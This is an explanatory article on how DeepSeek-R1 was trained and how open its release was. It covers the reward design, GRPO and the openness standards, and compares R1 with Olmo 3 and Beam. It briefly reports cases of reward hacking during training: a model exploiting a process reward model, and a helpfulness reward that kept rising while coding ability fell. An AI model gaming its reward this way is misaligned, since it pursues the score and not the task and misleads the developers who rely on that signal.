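# Open weights and open recipes: what the replication of DeepSeek-R1 shows about openness

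## How DeepSeek-R1 was trained

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means that before answering a question it writes out a long passage of working, trying approaches, checking them and sometimes abandoning them. DeepSeek let anyone download the model and published a report on how it was trained, but did not release the full training data or the training code. Research groups elsewhere then tried to rebuild R1 from the report. Their attempts are unusually good evidence of what other people get when a company publishes a model or the method behind it. This affects how fast AI capabilities spread and whether outsiders can inspect a powerful model or keep it in check.

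Newer models have since surpassed R1. In late 2026, the leading downloadable models trail the best closed ones by a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months in September.

### Terms and tests

A language model is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process to build up an answer. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. A model has open weights if the public can download them, regardless of how much its developer discloses about how it made them. The training recipe is the information needed to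 train the model again: the stages, algorithm, settings, reward rules, data and code.

Training a model means adjusting its weights. A developer first trains the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. All later training is called post-training, and R1 required two kinds.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies example answers and adjusts the weights so that the model gives each token of those answers a higher probability. The model thus learns to imitate the examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For chatbots, the scorer has often been a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer. In reinforcement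 learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the tasks have checkable answers, so an ordinary program can score them by comparing a final number with the known solution or running code against test cases.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the working that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, often by ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a stronger model's reasoning traces.

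Four tests come up again and again in the work on R1:

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a hard contest for high-school students, with fifteen problems to a paper and a number as each answer.
- MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty.
- GPQA Diamond consists of doctoral-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry.
- LiveCodeBench collects new programming problems over time from three contest sites.

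The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves on a single attempt. A model picks its tokens partly at random, so one attempt is a noisy measure. DeepSeek therefore averaged the scores of 64 sampled answers per question for AIME and GPQA Diamond, 16 for MATH-500, and 8 for LiveCodeBench.

### The method OpenAI kept secret

OpenAI announced a reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, before DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 scored 74.4% on AIME 2024, against 9.3% for GPT-4o, and that its accuracy kept rising with both more reinforcement learning and more computation per question. Other laboratories could conclude that reasoning training worked, but they could not copy it because the announcement names no specific algorithm, gives no reward rule and does not describe the training problems. OpenAI also withheld o1's raw reasoning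 traces and showed users a summary instead. Its reasons included user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring the traces for signs of misbehavior. The decision also kept competitors from training their own models on the traces.

Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) supplied much of the missing detail by describing an algorithm, the reward rules and the order of the training stages. They published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in *Nature* in September 2025. The published method reached scores similar to o1's, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether o1 had been trained the same way.

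### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning on a base model

DeepSeek trained two models, and R1-Zero was the experiment. The company took its own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and applied reinforcement learning to it directly, with no supervised fine-tuning beforehand. V3-Base has 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion take part in processing any one token. (It is a "mixture of experts", a network that saves computation by sending each token through a small selection of its parts.)

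Skipping the fine-tuning was a bet. As *DeepSeek-R1* explains the choice, human-written solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that lead to a right answer, so a model that begins by imitating them may explore less. DeepSeek therefore imposed very little. Each question came inside a fixed prompt that asked for the reasoning first and the answer afterwards, each between its own pair of tags. A program then added up two rewards of equal weight:

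- The accuracy reward depends on the final answer. A mathematics answer earns 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if not; for a programming problem, the program runs the code against test cases.
- The format reward depends on whether the reasoning sits between the proper tags.

Neither reward depends on the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek also kept neural reward models out of this stage because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score higher without getting better at the task.

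For the reasoning questions, DeepSeek gathered about 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bug-fixing tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. It left out mathematical proofs because the method can only train on what a program can check, and the correctness of proofs was hard to determine.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

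Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm DeepSeek researchers had published in 2024, uses these rewards to update the model's weights. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer counts as good or bad only relative to the others.

Suppose the model writes $G$ answers to a question and the program gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of answer $i$ is

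$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where *mean* is the average reward in the group and *std* the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. A positive advantage marks an answer that beat the group's average. GRPO then looks for the weights that maximize

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)\right], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(o_i \mid q)}$$

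The symbols mean the following:

- $\theta$ stands for the weights under training, and $\theta_{\mathrm{old}}$ for the weights at the moment the model wrote the answers.
- $q$ is a question from the training set and $o_i$ is the $i$-th answer to it. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over questions and sampled answers.
- $\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ writes answer $o_i$ to question $q$.
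- $\rho_i$ (shorthand for the ratio that DeepSeek writes out in full) is therefore how much more likely the answer has become since the model wrote it. A value of 1 means no change.
- $\mathrm{clip}$ holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Together with $\min$, which takes the smaller of the two products, it removes any gain from pushing a good answer's probability up, or a bad one's down, beyond those bounds in one round.
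- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. DeepSeek estimates it as $\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$, with both probabilities taken for answer $o_i$. The estimate is zero where the two agree and positive otherwise.
- $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. DeepSeek used 0.001, a light penalty, and replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 steps.

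Take a question with four answers, of which only one is correct, so that the accuracy rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of $(0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2)/4$, or 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of $(1-0.25)/0.433 = 1.73$, and each wrong answer gets $(0-0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$. Before the first update every ratio is 1, and the training step makes the correct answer more probable and the three wrong ones less so, with three times as much weight on the correct answer as on any wrong one. (If all four answers also earn the format reward, nothing changes, because the mean rises by the same amount.)

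If three of the four answers had been right, each correct one would have received only 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so a correct answer counts for more when it is rare. When all the answers are right or all are wrong, their rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from them. The model therefore learns only from questions it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and a base model that never produces a correct answer cannot learn from this procedure.

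Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older alternative to GRPO, trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. It then reinforces the model for doing better than predicted. The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it requires a lot of memory and computation. Prediction is also difficult for long reasoning, because a trace may reverse itself halfway through, which makes the first half a poor guide to the outcome. GRPO needs no value model because it compares each answer with the group's average reward, which directly estimates how well the model currently does on that question.

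The case for GRPO over PPO is based more on computing resources and convenience than on final quality. When DeepSeek compared the two on mathematics problems, using a smaller model with 16 billion parameters, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting but came close after careful tuning.

### What the training produced

At each step of R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek used 32 questions with 16 answers each, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Guo and colleagues report that pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common final answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7%.

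The answers also grew longer, and their style changed. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent in the model's output as at the start. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000. DeepSeek presents this as a strategy the model developed by itself, and the reward did not specify it. But at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped, so some of the late growth came from the change of settings. The word counts also don't show whether training created the habit of rechecking or amplified one that V3-Base already had.

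R1-Zero worked poorly as a product. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese and English within a single trace. It was also weak at writing and general conversation because it had been trained only on problems with checkable answers.

### The four stages of R1

With R1, DeepSeek tried to keep R1-Zero's reasoning ability and fix its other weaknesses. The company saved a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) after each of the first three training stages and named the checkpoints Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

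**Cold-start fine-tuning.** DeepSeek collected thousands of reasoning problems, had R1-Zero write several traces for each, and kept the traces that were readable and had a correct answer. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more traces using these as examples, and people checked its output. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the resulting traces to get Dev1. Dev1 was readable and followed instructions far better than R1-Zero, but it scored lower on AIME 2024, at 59.0%, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of training examples.

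**Reasoning reinforcement learning.** DeepSeek then ran GRPO on Dev1 and added a reward for language consistency, equal to the share of words in the trace that were in the intended language. In a trial on a smaller model, that reward kept the language consistent but slightly worsened coding performance. DeepSeek also set the clipping parameter $\varepsilon$ to 10, a very large value. This puts the upper bound on the probability ratio at 11 and the lower bound at −9. Since the ratio can't be negative, the clip limits only increases. DeepSeek found that a low setting discarded the learning signal from many tokens, while a high one risked instability. AIME accuracy recovered to 74.0% in Dev2, and instruction-following hardly changed.

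**Fine-tuning on 800,000 samples.** DeepSeek used the checkpoint from the reasoning stage to answer a large set of problems several times each and kept only the correct answers, a procedure called rejection sampling. This produced about 600,000 reasoning samples. Where no simple rule could check an answer, DeepSeek used its chat model V3 to compare the answer with a reference solution. About 200,000 more samples, partly reused from V3's training, covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on all the samples to make Dev3. The largest gain was in software editing, where the score on the Aider-Polyglot test rose from 25.6% to 44.8%.

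**Final reinforcement learning.** The last 1,700 steps combined rule-based rewards for reasoning with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the final 400 steps because longer exposure led to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. This stage mainly improved the quality of ordinary conversation.

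The table gives the percentage scores reported in *DeepSeek-R1*. V3, the chat model that DeepSeek had made earlier from the same base, is included for comparison and is not a stage of R1. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about its output, and AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often an AI judge prefers the model's responses on open-ended requests.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
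|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 90.2 | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.2 | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval | 86.1 | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 70.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

R1 scored 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, a difference of less than a third of a question on a fifteen-question exam, and more than four points lower on GPQA Diamond. R1's four training stages produced readable traces, better code and a usable assistant, but R1-Zero was already about as strong in mathematics and science.

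For anyone trying to rebuild R1, it matters that both rounds of fine-tuning started from V3-Base. R1 therefore does not inherit R1-Zero's weights; R1-Zero contributed only text. Likewise, Dev3 does not inherit Dev2's weights, and the reinforcement learning done on Dev2 affected the final model only through the samples that the resulting checkpoint generated. Fine-tuning on a few thousand cleaned-up traces was enough to raise V3-Base's AIME score to 59.0%, from 15.6% at the start of R1-Zero's training.

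R1 performed roughly on par with o1. The December 2024 version of o1 scored 79.2% on AIME 2024 and 96.4% on MATH-500, each within a point of R1, and led on GPQA Diamond with 75.7%. DeepSeek took these figures from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China, so the two companies did not test under identical conditions. R1 may also have seen some of the test problems in training, since old contest problems circulate on the web. DeepSeek removed training text that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, but concedes that this filter would miss a paraphrase. The 2025 AIME is a better check for memorization because its problems appeared after R1's training. R1 solved 75% of them, slightly fewer than o1's 80%, which rules out memorized answers as the main explanation for R1's scores.

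DeepSeek also used the 800,000 samples to fine-tune six smaller open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and released their weights. It did not apply reinforcement learning to these distilled models, which learned R1's way of reasoning only by imitation.

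## Open weights, open recipes and what DeepSeek published

DeepSeek announced R1 on January 20, 2025 as a "fully open-source model". DeepSeek (2025) released the weights and accompanying code under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and resell them. The company also allowed customers to train their own models on text from its paid service. OpenAI had made this kind of copying harder by hiding o1's reasoning traces. But DeepSeek's release did not include the training data or the training code, and the best-known definition of open-source AI requires training code. People who disagree about whether R1 is open are often talking about different parts of the release.

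### The parts of a release

A developer can publish some parts of a model and keep others back. The weights are the most valuable part, since producing them takes most of the money, but they are only a long list of numbers. A user also needs the architecture, which is the arrangement of layers and calculations that use those numbers, and inference code, which runs text through the model. Open-weight releases normally include both, but the user still has to find the hardware. Guo and colleagues' example commands for running R1 use 16 H800s, data-center chips (GPUs) that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

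Developers can let people download a model's weights but restrict how they use them. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) uses "completeness" for how many parts a developer releases and "openness" for whether the licenses let people use those parts freely. Under this definition, BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience collaboration, is not open because its license restricts what people may do with it. GPT-J, from the research group EleutherAI, is open because its Apache 2.0 license has no such restrictions. The paper also cites a count in which about 65% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had no license.

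An open recipe takes more than a description of the method. A research paper usually gives the stages, the algorithm and the reward rules in prose. To carry them out, an outside group also needs:

- The hyperparameters, which are the settings a developer chooses before a run. They include the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), the number of answers the model writes to each question and the maximum length of an answer.
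- The reward code, which decides whether an answer is correct. DeepSeek's rule that a mathematics answer earns 1 if it matches the reference leaves a programmer to decide whether 0.5 matches 1/2. A checker that gets this wrong will punish correct answers.
- The prompts. Some wrap the training questions, and others instruct a helper model to rewrite traces or judge answers.
- The data, meaning the problems, reference answers, test cases and example traces.
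- The training code, which coordinates all of this across hundreds of chips.

A recipe is open to the extent that outsiders can get these things, so openness here is a matter of degree.

Some releases also include checkpoints saved during training, which let researchers see when an ability appeared or restart training from the middle. A few developers also publish the trillions of tokens used to train the base model. This data matters because post-training builds on what the base model has already learned. A fully open model comes with its weights, the training data for every stage, the training code and intermediate checkpoints.

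### Two standards

White and colleagues sort releases into three cumulative classes, using a list of 17 components. Class III, Open Model, requires the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, a model card (a short document on the model's intended uses and limits) and a data card (a summary of the training data). Class II, Open Tooling, adds the code for training, running and testing the model, along with the evaluation data. Class I, Open Science, adds the datasets, the code that prepared them, a detailed research paper and intermediate checkpoints.

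Under the framework, a release that lacks a required component, or includes one under a restrictive license, drops to a lower class or receives no classification. Developers classify their own models, and the framework relies on other people to report false claims.

Slides on the framework from FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers, list the uses of each class. Class III is enough to fine-tune a model and build products on it. Class II lets users understand the training process and check benchmark claims. The slides list "reproduction of a similar model" only under Class I. The groups that tried to rebuild R1 had a Class III release at best, so they were attempting something the framework's promoters associate with full disclosure.

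The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in 2024. It starts from four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it and to share it. In software, these freedoms depend on having the source code, since few people can usefully edit a finished program. For a machine-learning system, the definition requires three elements in its place:

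- Parameters, which include the weights, under terms that the Open Source Initiative approves.
- Code, meaning the complete source code used to train and run the system. It has to specify in full how the developer processed and filtered the data and how the training was done, including the settings.
- Data information, detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The developer must describe all the training data, including data it cannot share, and explain where the data came from and how it selected, labeled and filtered them. It must also list the public and purchasable data and where to get them.

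The table compares the two standards. It draws on a checklist in which the Open Source Initiative matched its definition to the framework's components.

| Part | Class III | Class II | Class I | Open Source AI Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights and architecture | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Evaluation results | Required | Required | Required | Optional |
| Account of the training data | Summary | Summary | Summary | Complete description |
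| Training and inference code | No | Required | Required | Required |
| Code that prepared the data | No | No | Required | Required |
| The datasets themselves | No | No | Required | No, but with a list of obtainable data |
| Intermediate checkpoints | No | No | Required | Optional |

The definition falls between Class II and Class I because it is stricter than Class II about the code that prepared the data and more lenient than Class I about the data itself. It is unclear whether the framework requires an open license for data. White and colleagues accept datasets under any license, or none, when they define the component, but they write in their discussion of limitations that the data must have an open license.

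Neither standard includes an official ruling on R1. Volunteers tested drafts of the Open Source AI Definition on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. The Open Source Initiative treats these results as part of the drafting process, not as certifications, and does not review individual systems. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* supports the definition but points out that a working standard will eventually need a way to check whole systems as well as their licenses.

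### Release the data, or describe them?

The relationship between weights and training data was the most discussed subject during the drafting. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* defends accepting a description in place of some data, partly by arguing that training data are not the AI equivalent of source code. Programmers change a program by editing its source code, but someone who wants to change a trained model usually trains the existing weights further on new examples, without using the original dataset. When the drafting volunteers ranked what people need to modify a system, they put the training and data-processing code above the training data.

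The rest of the defense is legal. Many developers may lawfully train on data that they may not share, such as medical records or copyrighted text. What counts as public domain also varies by country, so a developer may be sure that it can use a text but unsure whether others can. The Open Source Initiative argues that limiting open-source AI to data that everyone may copy would shrink it to a tiny niche, while proprietary developers trained on everything else. The organization therefore sets different requirements for four kinds of data. Developers must share open data, say where to find public data and where to obtain data that third parties supply or sell, and describe in detail the data they cannot share. With such a description, a hospital could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records.

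According to the Open Source Initiative's summary, supporters of full release reply that anything less compromises reproducibility, transparency and security. White and colleagues require full release for their highest class, and they say developers withhold data more often than any other part of a release.

Which side is right depends on what the outsider wants to do. The argument about source code is persuasive for people who want to adapt a model, since they can do that with the weights and some code. It is much less persuasive for people who want to check how the model was made, because they have to trust the developer's description. DeepSeek reports, for example, that it filtered test questions out of R1's training data, but only someone who has the data can confirm that the filter worked.

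The legal argument is also stronger for some data than for others. Most of the 800,000 samples in R1's second round of fine-tuning are answers that DeepSeek's own models wrote to problems with checkable solutions. Patient privacy doesn't apply to them, and although someone else may own the problems, DeepSeek lets its customers train on the same sort of text. The definition itself requires only a list of publicly available data and their locations, but the *Answers* also require developers to supply all training data that can legally be shared. On that stricter reading, DeepSeek would have to publish a large part of the fine-tuning set.

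Part of this dispute can be tested by experiment, because the definition refers to a "substantially equivalent system". If skilled people can build a comparable model from a description, the description was good enough for that purpose, even if it left things out. The attempts to rebuild R1 come close to such an experiment, although DeepSeek published much less than the complete description the definition requires.

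### What DeepSeek published, and when

DeepSeek disclosed R1's recipe in two parts, eight months apart. The January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* gave the four training stages, the GRPO formula, the reward rules and R1-Zero's full prompt template. It gave only rounded sizes for the fine-tuning data.

The DeepSeek-R1 paper also described two approaches that had failed, which can save other groups months of work. One was a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct, and the model being trained learned to exploit the scorer. The other was Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and helped earlier programs master Go. Text branches into far more continuations than a board game does. DeepSeek limited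 the branching to keep the search manageable, but the model could then get stuck on mediocre solutions, and the network meant to guide the search was hard to train.

The January report left out most of the numerical details of training. It included the GRPO formula without values for $G$, $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$, and gave neither the learning rate nor the number of reinforcement learning problems. R1-Zero's best-known result, its pass@1 on AIME 2024, rose from 71.0% in the January report to 77.9% in the version published in September, so groups that began early in the year were aiming for a lower score.

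The *Nature* paper and its supplement filled in many of these gaps. Guo and colleagues report that they fine-tuned V3-Base with a learning rate that fell from $5\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$, in batches of 128 samples, over two to three passes through the data. They also give the starting learning rate for each of the six smaller distilled models, from $10^{-4}$ for the smallest to $2\times10^{-5}$ for the largest.

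They also list the reinforcement learning settings for a trial run on Qwen-32B, an open-weight base model with 32 billion parameters. In each round, the model wrote 8,192 answers, and the software split them at random into 16 batches and trained the model on each batch once. By the last batch, the weights had changed 15 times since the model wrote the answers, so the probability ratio in GRPO had drifted away from 1 and the clipping began to matter. The formula doesn't specify how many updates to make per round, so a group that had only the January report had to guess.

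The supplement is also more specific about data. It gives the number of reinforcement learning problems in each subject and lists another 66,000 general requests for training helpfulness and 12,000 prompts for testing harmlessness. (Its summary table gives 17,000 as the total for programming, but the text describes 17,000 contest problems plus the bug-fixing tasks.) Of the science questions, 46.5% are in chemistry, 30.7% in biology and 15.5% in physics.

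The fine-tuning set has exactly 804,745 samples:

| Domain | Samples | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Programming | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |

Multiplying the counts by the lengths gives about 4.3 billion tokens. Three quarters of the samples are mathematics or programming.

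The supplement explains how DeepSeek made test cases for programming problems. The company had collected 5,151 problems from the contest site Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, but the sites do not publish their hidden test cases, and without tests a program cannot check a solution. DeepSeek had an earlier model, V2.5, write programs that generate test inputs. The company then ran solutions known to be correct and threw out any test case on which they failed. Of the rest, it kept the tests that exposed flaws in solutions known to be wrong. DeepSeek published the prompt it used to generate the tests, but it does not list the tests themselves among the items it released. An outside group can follow the same steps, but it will end up with different tests and thus a slightly different reward.

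Other prompts in the supplement show how DeepSeek turned a trace into a readable solution, how V3 judged an answer against a reference, and how a model compared two responses for helpfulness. DeepSeek described its training software in prose, so an experienced engineer would recognize the design but would still have to write the program. Separate modules generate the answers, run the reward and reference models, apply the rule-based checks and update the weights. Each module that loads a model then clears it from the chips' memory to make room for the next.

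The section on open weights, code and data in DeepSeek's supplement lists the weights of R1, R1-Zero and the six distilled models, the basic inference code, usage guidelines and a "data sample".

| Published by January 2025 | Added in September 2025 | Not released |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of R1, R1-Zero and six distilled models, under the MIT license; inference code | | Weights of the intermediate checkpoints Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 |
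| Training stages, GRPO formula and failed approaches | Hyperparameters; description of the training software | Training code |
| Reward rules in prose; R1-Zero's prompt template | Prompts for judging answers, rewriting traces and generating tests | Reward code, generated test cases and the two reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness |
| Rounded sizes of the fine-tuning data | Counts by domain for both kinds of training; a data sample | The full set of reinforcement learning problems and the 804,745 fine-tuning samples |
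| | General description of the base model's data; cost of post-training | The base model's training data |

The missing code is enough for R1 to fail the Open Source AI Definition. Users of the Open Source Initiative's forum concluded this soon after the release, in the thread *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?*, and found that the data information was missing too. The supplement has since provided some of that information, but it falls far short of the required account of where all the data came from.

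One forum user pointed out that the online tool for the Model Openness Framework lists R1 as Class III. That rating looks generous, because Class III requires a data card and the European Open Source AI Index, which rates models part by part, found no datasheet (a fuller document of the same kind) for R1 in December 2025. The index had overlooked the *Nature* paper, whose tables contain some of the information a data card would, but a strict reader could still conclude that R1 doesn't qualify for any class in the framework.

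According to the index, DeepSeek had released the weights of V3-Base, the model R1 was built on, under a separate license, which forum users described as restricting some uses. R1's MIT license does not change those terms for a group that repeats the post-training from V3-Base.

### The argument over the data disclosure

The fullest published criticism of these disclosures is a commentary in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence* by an AI governance researcher, who explained the reasons for it in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* (2026). The critic admires the technical work but complains that the main text of the *Nature* paper has only one sentence on where the data came from, which states that all of it came from the internet. The supplement gives the number of problems but, according to the critic, leaves out where they came from, how DeepSeek collected them, and whether they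 are biased or under copyright. The essay compares this to reporting a chemistry experiment without naming the reagents.

That criticism is too strong for the supplement as a whole. Guo and colleagues name Codeforces and AtCoder as sources, trace the bug-fixing tasks to real problem reports on the code-sharing site GitHub, and attribute the science and logic questions in the fine-tuning set to public textbooks and online repositories. The criticism does hold for mathematics, the largest category in the fine-tuning set and the largest source of reasoning problems for reinforcement learning. For these problems, the supplement gives topics, languages and a range of difficulty, from regional contests to international Olympiads, but no source. A group that wants to repeat the training has to assemble its own collection and hope that the difficulty is similar, because difficulty matters a great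 deal under GRPO.

The base model's data are even less visible. Guo and colleagues describe 14.8 trillion tokens from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no deliberate use of synthetic text. They acknowledge that some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly. *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, in Science News, raised the same point, but DeepSeek did not reply to the magazine's request for comment. Because the dataset is private, nobody outside the company can measure how much text from OpenAI's models it contains.

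Peer review improved the record. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek responded to the reviewers by clarifying technical details, including the kinds of training data and the model's safety, and by describing the model in less human terms. In January, *DeepSeek-R1* had presented a passage in which the model interrupts itself with "Wait, wait" as an "aha moment" for both the model and its developers. A reader could easily have thought that the model had developed its lively, first-person style by itself. In the supplement, Guo and colleagues explain that this style mainly reflects their own choices. They wrote the cold-start examples that way because users found such reasoning more engaging, so R1 says "I" where R1-Zero tends to say "we" or avoid pronouns. They add that the style may lead users to trust the model more than they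 should.

Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, told Scientific American that it set "a very welcome precedent", because it is hard to judge whether a system poses risks when its developer shares little about how it was made. Review at a good journal can get a company to explain its work better. But DeepSeek did not publish the full datasets or the training code, and the process took until September, well after the first groups had started to rebuild R1 from the January report.

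### What the training cost

The supplement also put the cost of R1's post-training at about $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. R1-Zero trained for about 198 hours on 512 H800 GPUs, or 101,376 GPU-hours. R1 took roughly 80 hours on the same number of GPUs, or 40,960 GPU-hours, and creating the fine-tuning data took another 5,000. The total is about 147,000 GPU-hours.

The arithmetic is sound, but Guo and colleagues describe R1's run as "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours", and four full days are 96 hours. Using 96 hours would raise the total to about $311,000.

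The $294,000 figure covers only the runs that produced the final models, priced at market rent. It excludes salaries and the preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, using older A100 chips. It also excludes the cost of training V3-Base. DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost roughly $6 million at the same hourly price, about twenty times as much as the post-training. Quoting $294,000 as the cost of building R1 therefore leaves out some 95% of the computing bill.

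For a group that wants to repeat the post-training, however, the smaller number is the relevant one. DeepSeek had already published V3-Base's weights, so others could start from them without paying to train the base model again. They would still have to pay for their own failed runs, because DeepSeek's figure covers runs whose settings the company had already worked out, and in January it had not published most of those settings.

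### A fully open model and an ambiguous "recipe"

In November 2025, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, released a family of models along with almost everything DeepSeek kept back. Ai2's *Olmo 3* describes the release of the whole "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint, dataset and software dependency needed to make and change the models. The family has models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, including base models, reasoning models called Think, chat models called Instruct, and RL-Zero models, which, like R1-Zero, were trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. Ai2 counts a model as fully open when its training data, code and weights are all public, and says Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus also qualify.

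Ai2's account of Olmo 3 covers every category in the list at the start of this section. Researchers can trace a behavior of the model to the data and training decisions behind it, which nobody outside DeepSeek can do with R1. On Ai2's own tests, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model was the strongest fully open model of its kind at release, but was somewhat behind the best open-weight models of similar size, such as Qwen 3 32B. Ai2 trained its model on about one-sixth as many tokens as Qwen 3 32B.

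Training a fully disclosed model still takes a lot of computing. In December 2025, Ai2 released an improved version, Olmo 3.1, after continuing the reinforcement learning of the larger reasoning model for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. That is about 113,000 GPU-hours, more than DeepSeek reported for all of R1-Zero's training, though the two organizations may have used different chips. The extra training raised the AIME score by at least five points. Another group could download the same data and code, but it would need a similar amount of computing to repeat the run, and it would not get exactly the same weights. The Open Source Initiative notes in its *Answers* that even a system's creators have trouble repeating a training process reliably.

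Beam, the first large language model from the American startup Reflection AI, is harder to classify because the company uses the word "recipe" in a different sense. According to FutureSearch, Reflection presented the model on October 5, 2026 and released the weights on October 16 under the Apache 2.0 license. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them to process each token.

Deutscher (2026) reports in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* that, besides the standard weights, Reflection published compressed versions that need less memory and a small "drafter" model that speeds up Beam by proposing text for it to check. Reflection also released ready-made configurations for popular software that runs language models, and tools that measure how a user's changes affect the model's abilities and safety guardrails. The recipes are code templates for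 fine-tuning Beam. Reflection planned to add more within days, including one for training Beam on its own improved outputs.

These templates help people customize Beam, but they do not show how Reflection trained it, so they are not a training recipe like DeepSeek's report. Deutscher's list includes no training data, original training code or intermediate checkpoints. Beam is therefore an open-weight model with unusually good customization tools. DeepSeek, by contrast, explained how it trained R1 but left outsiders to write the training code themselves.

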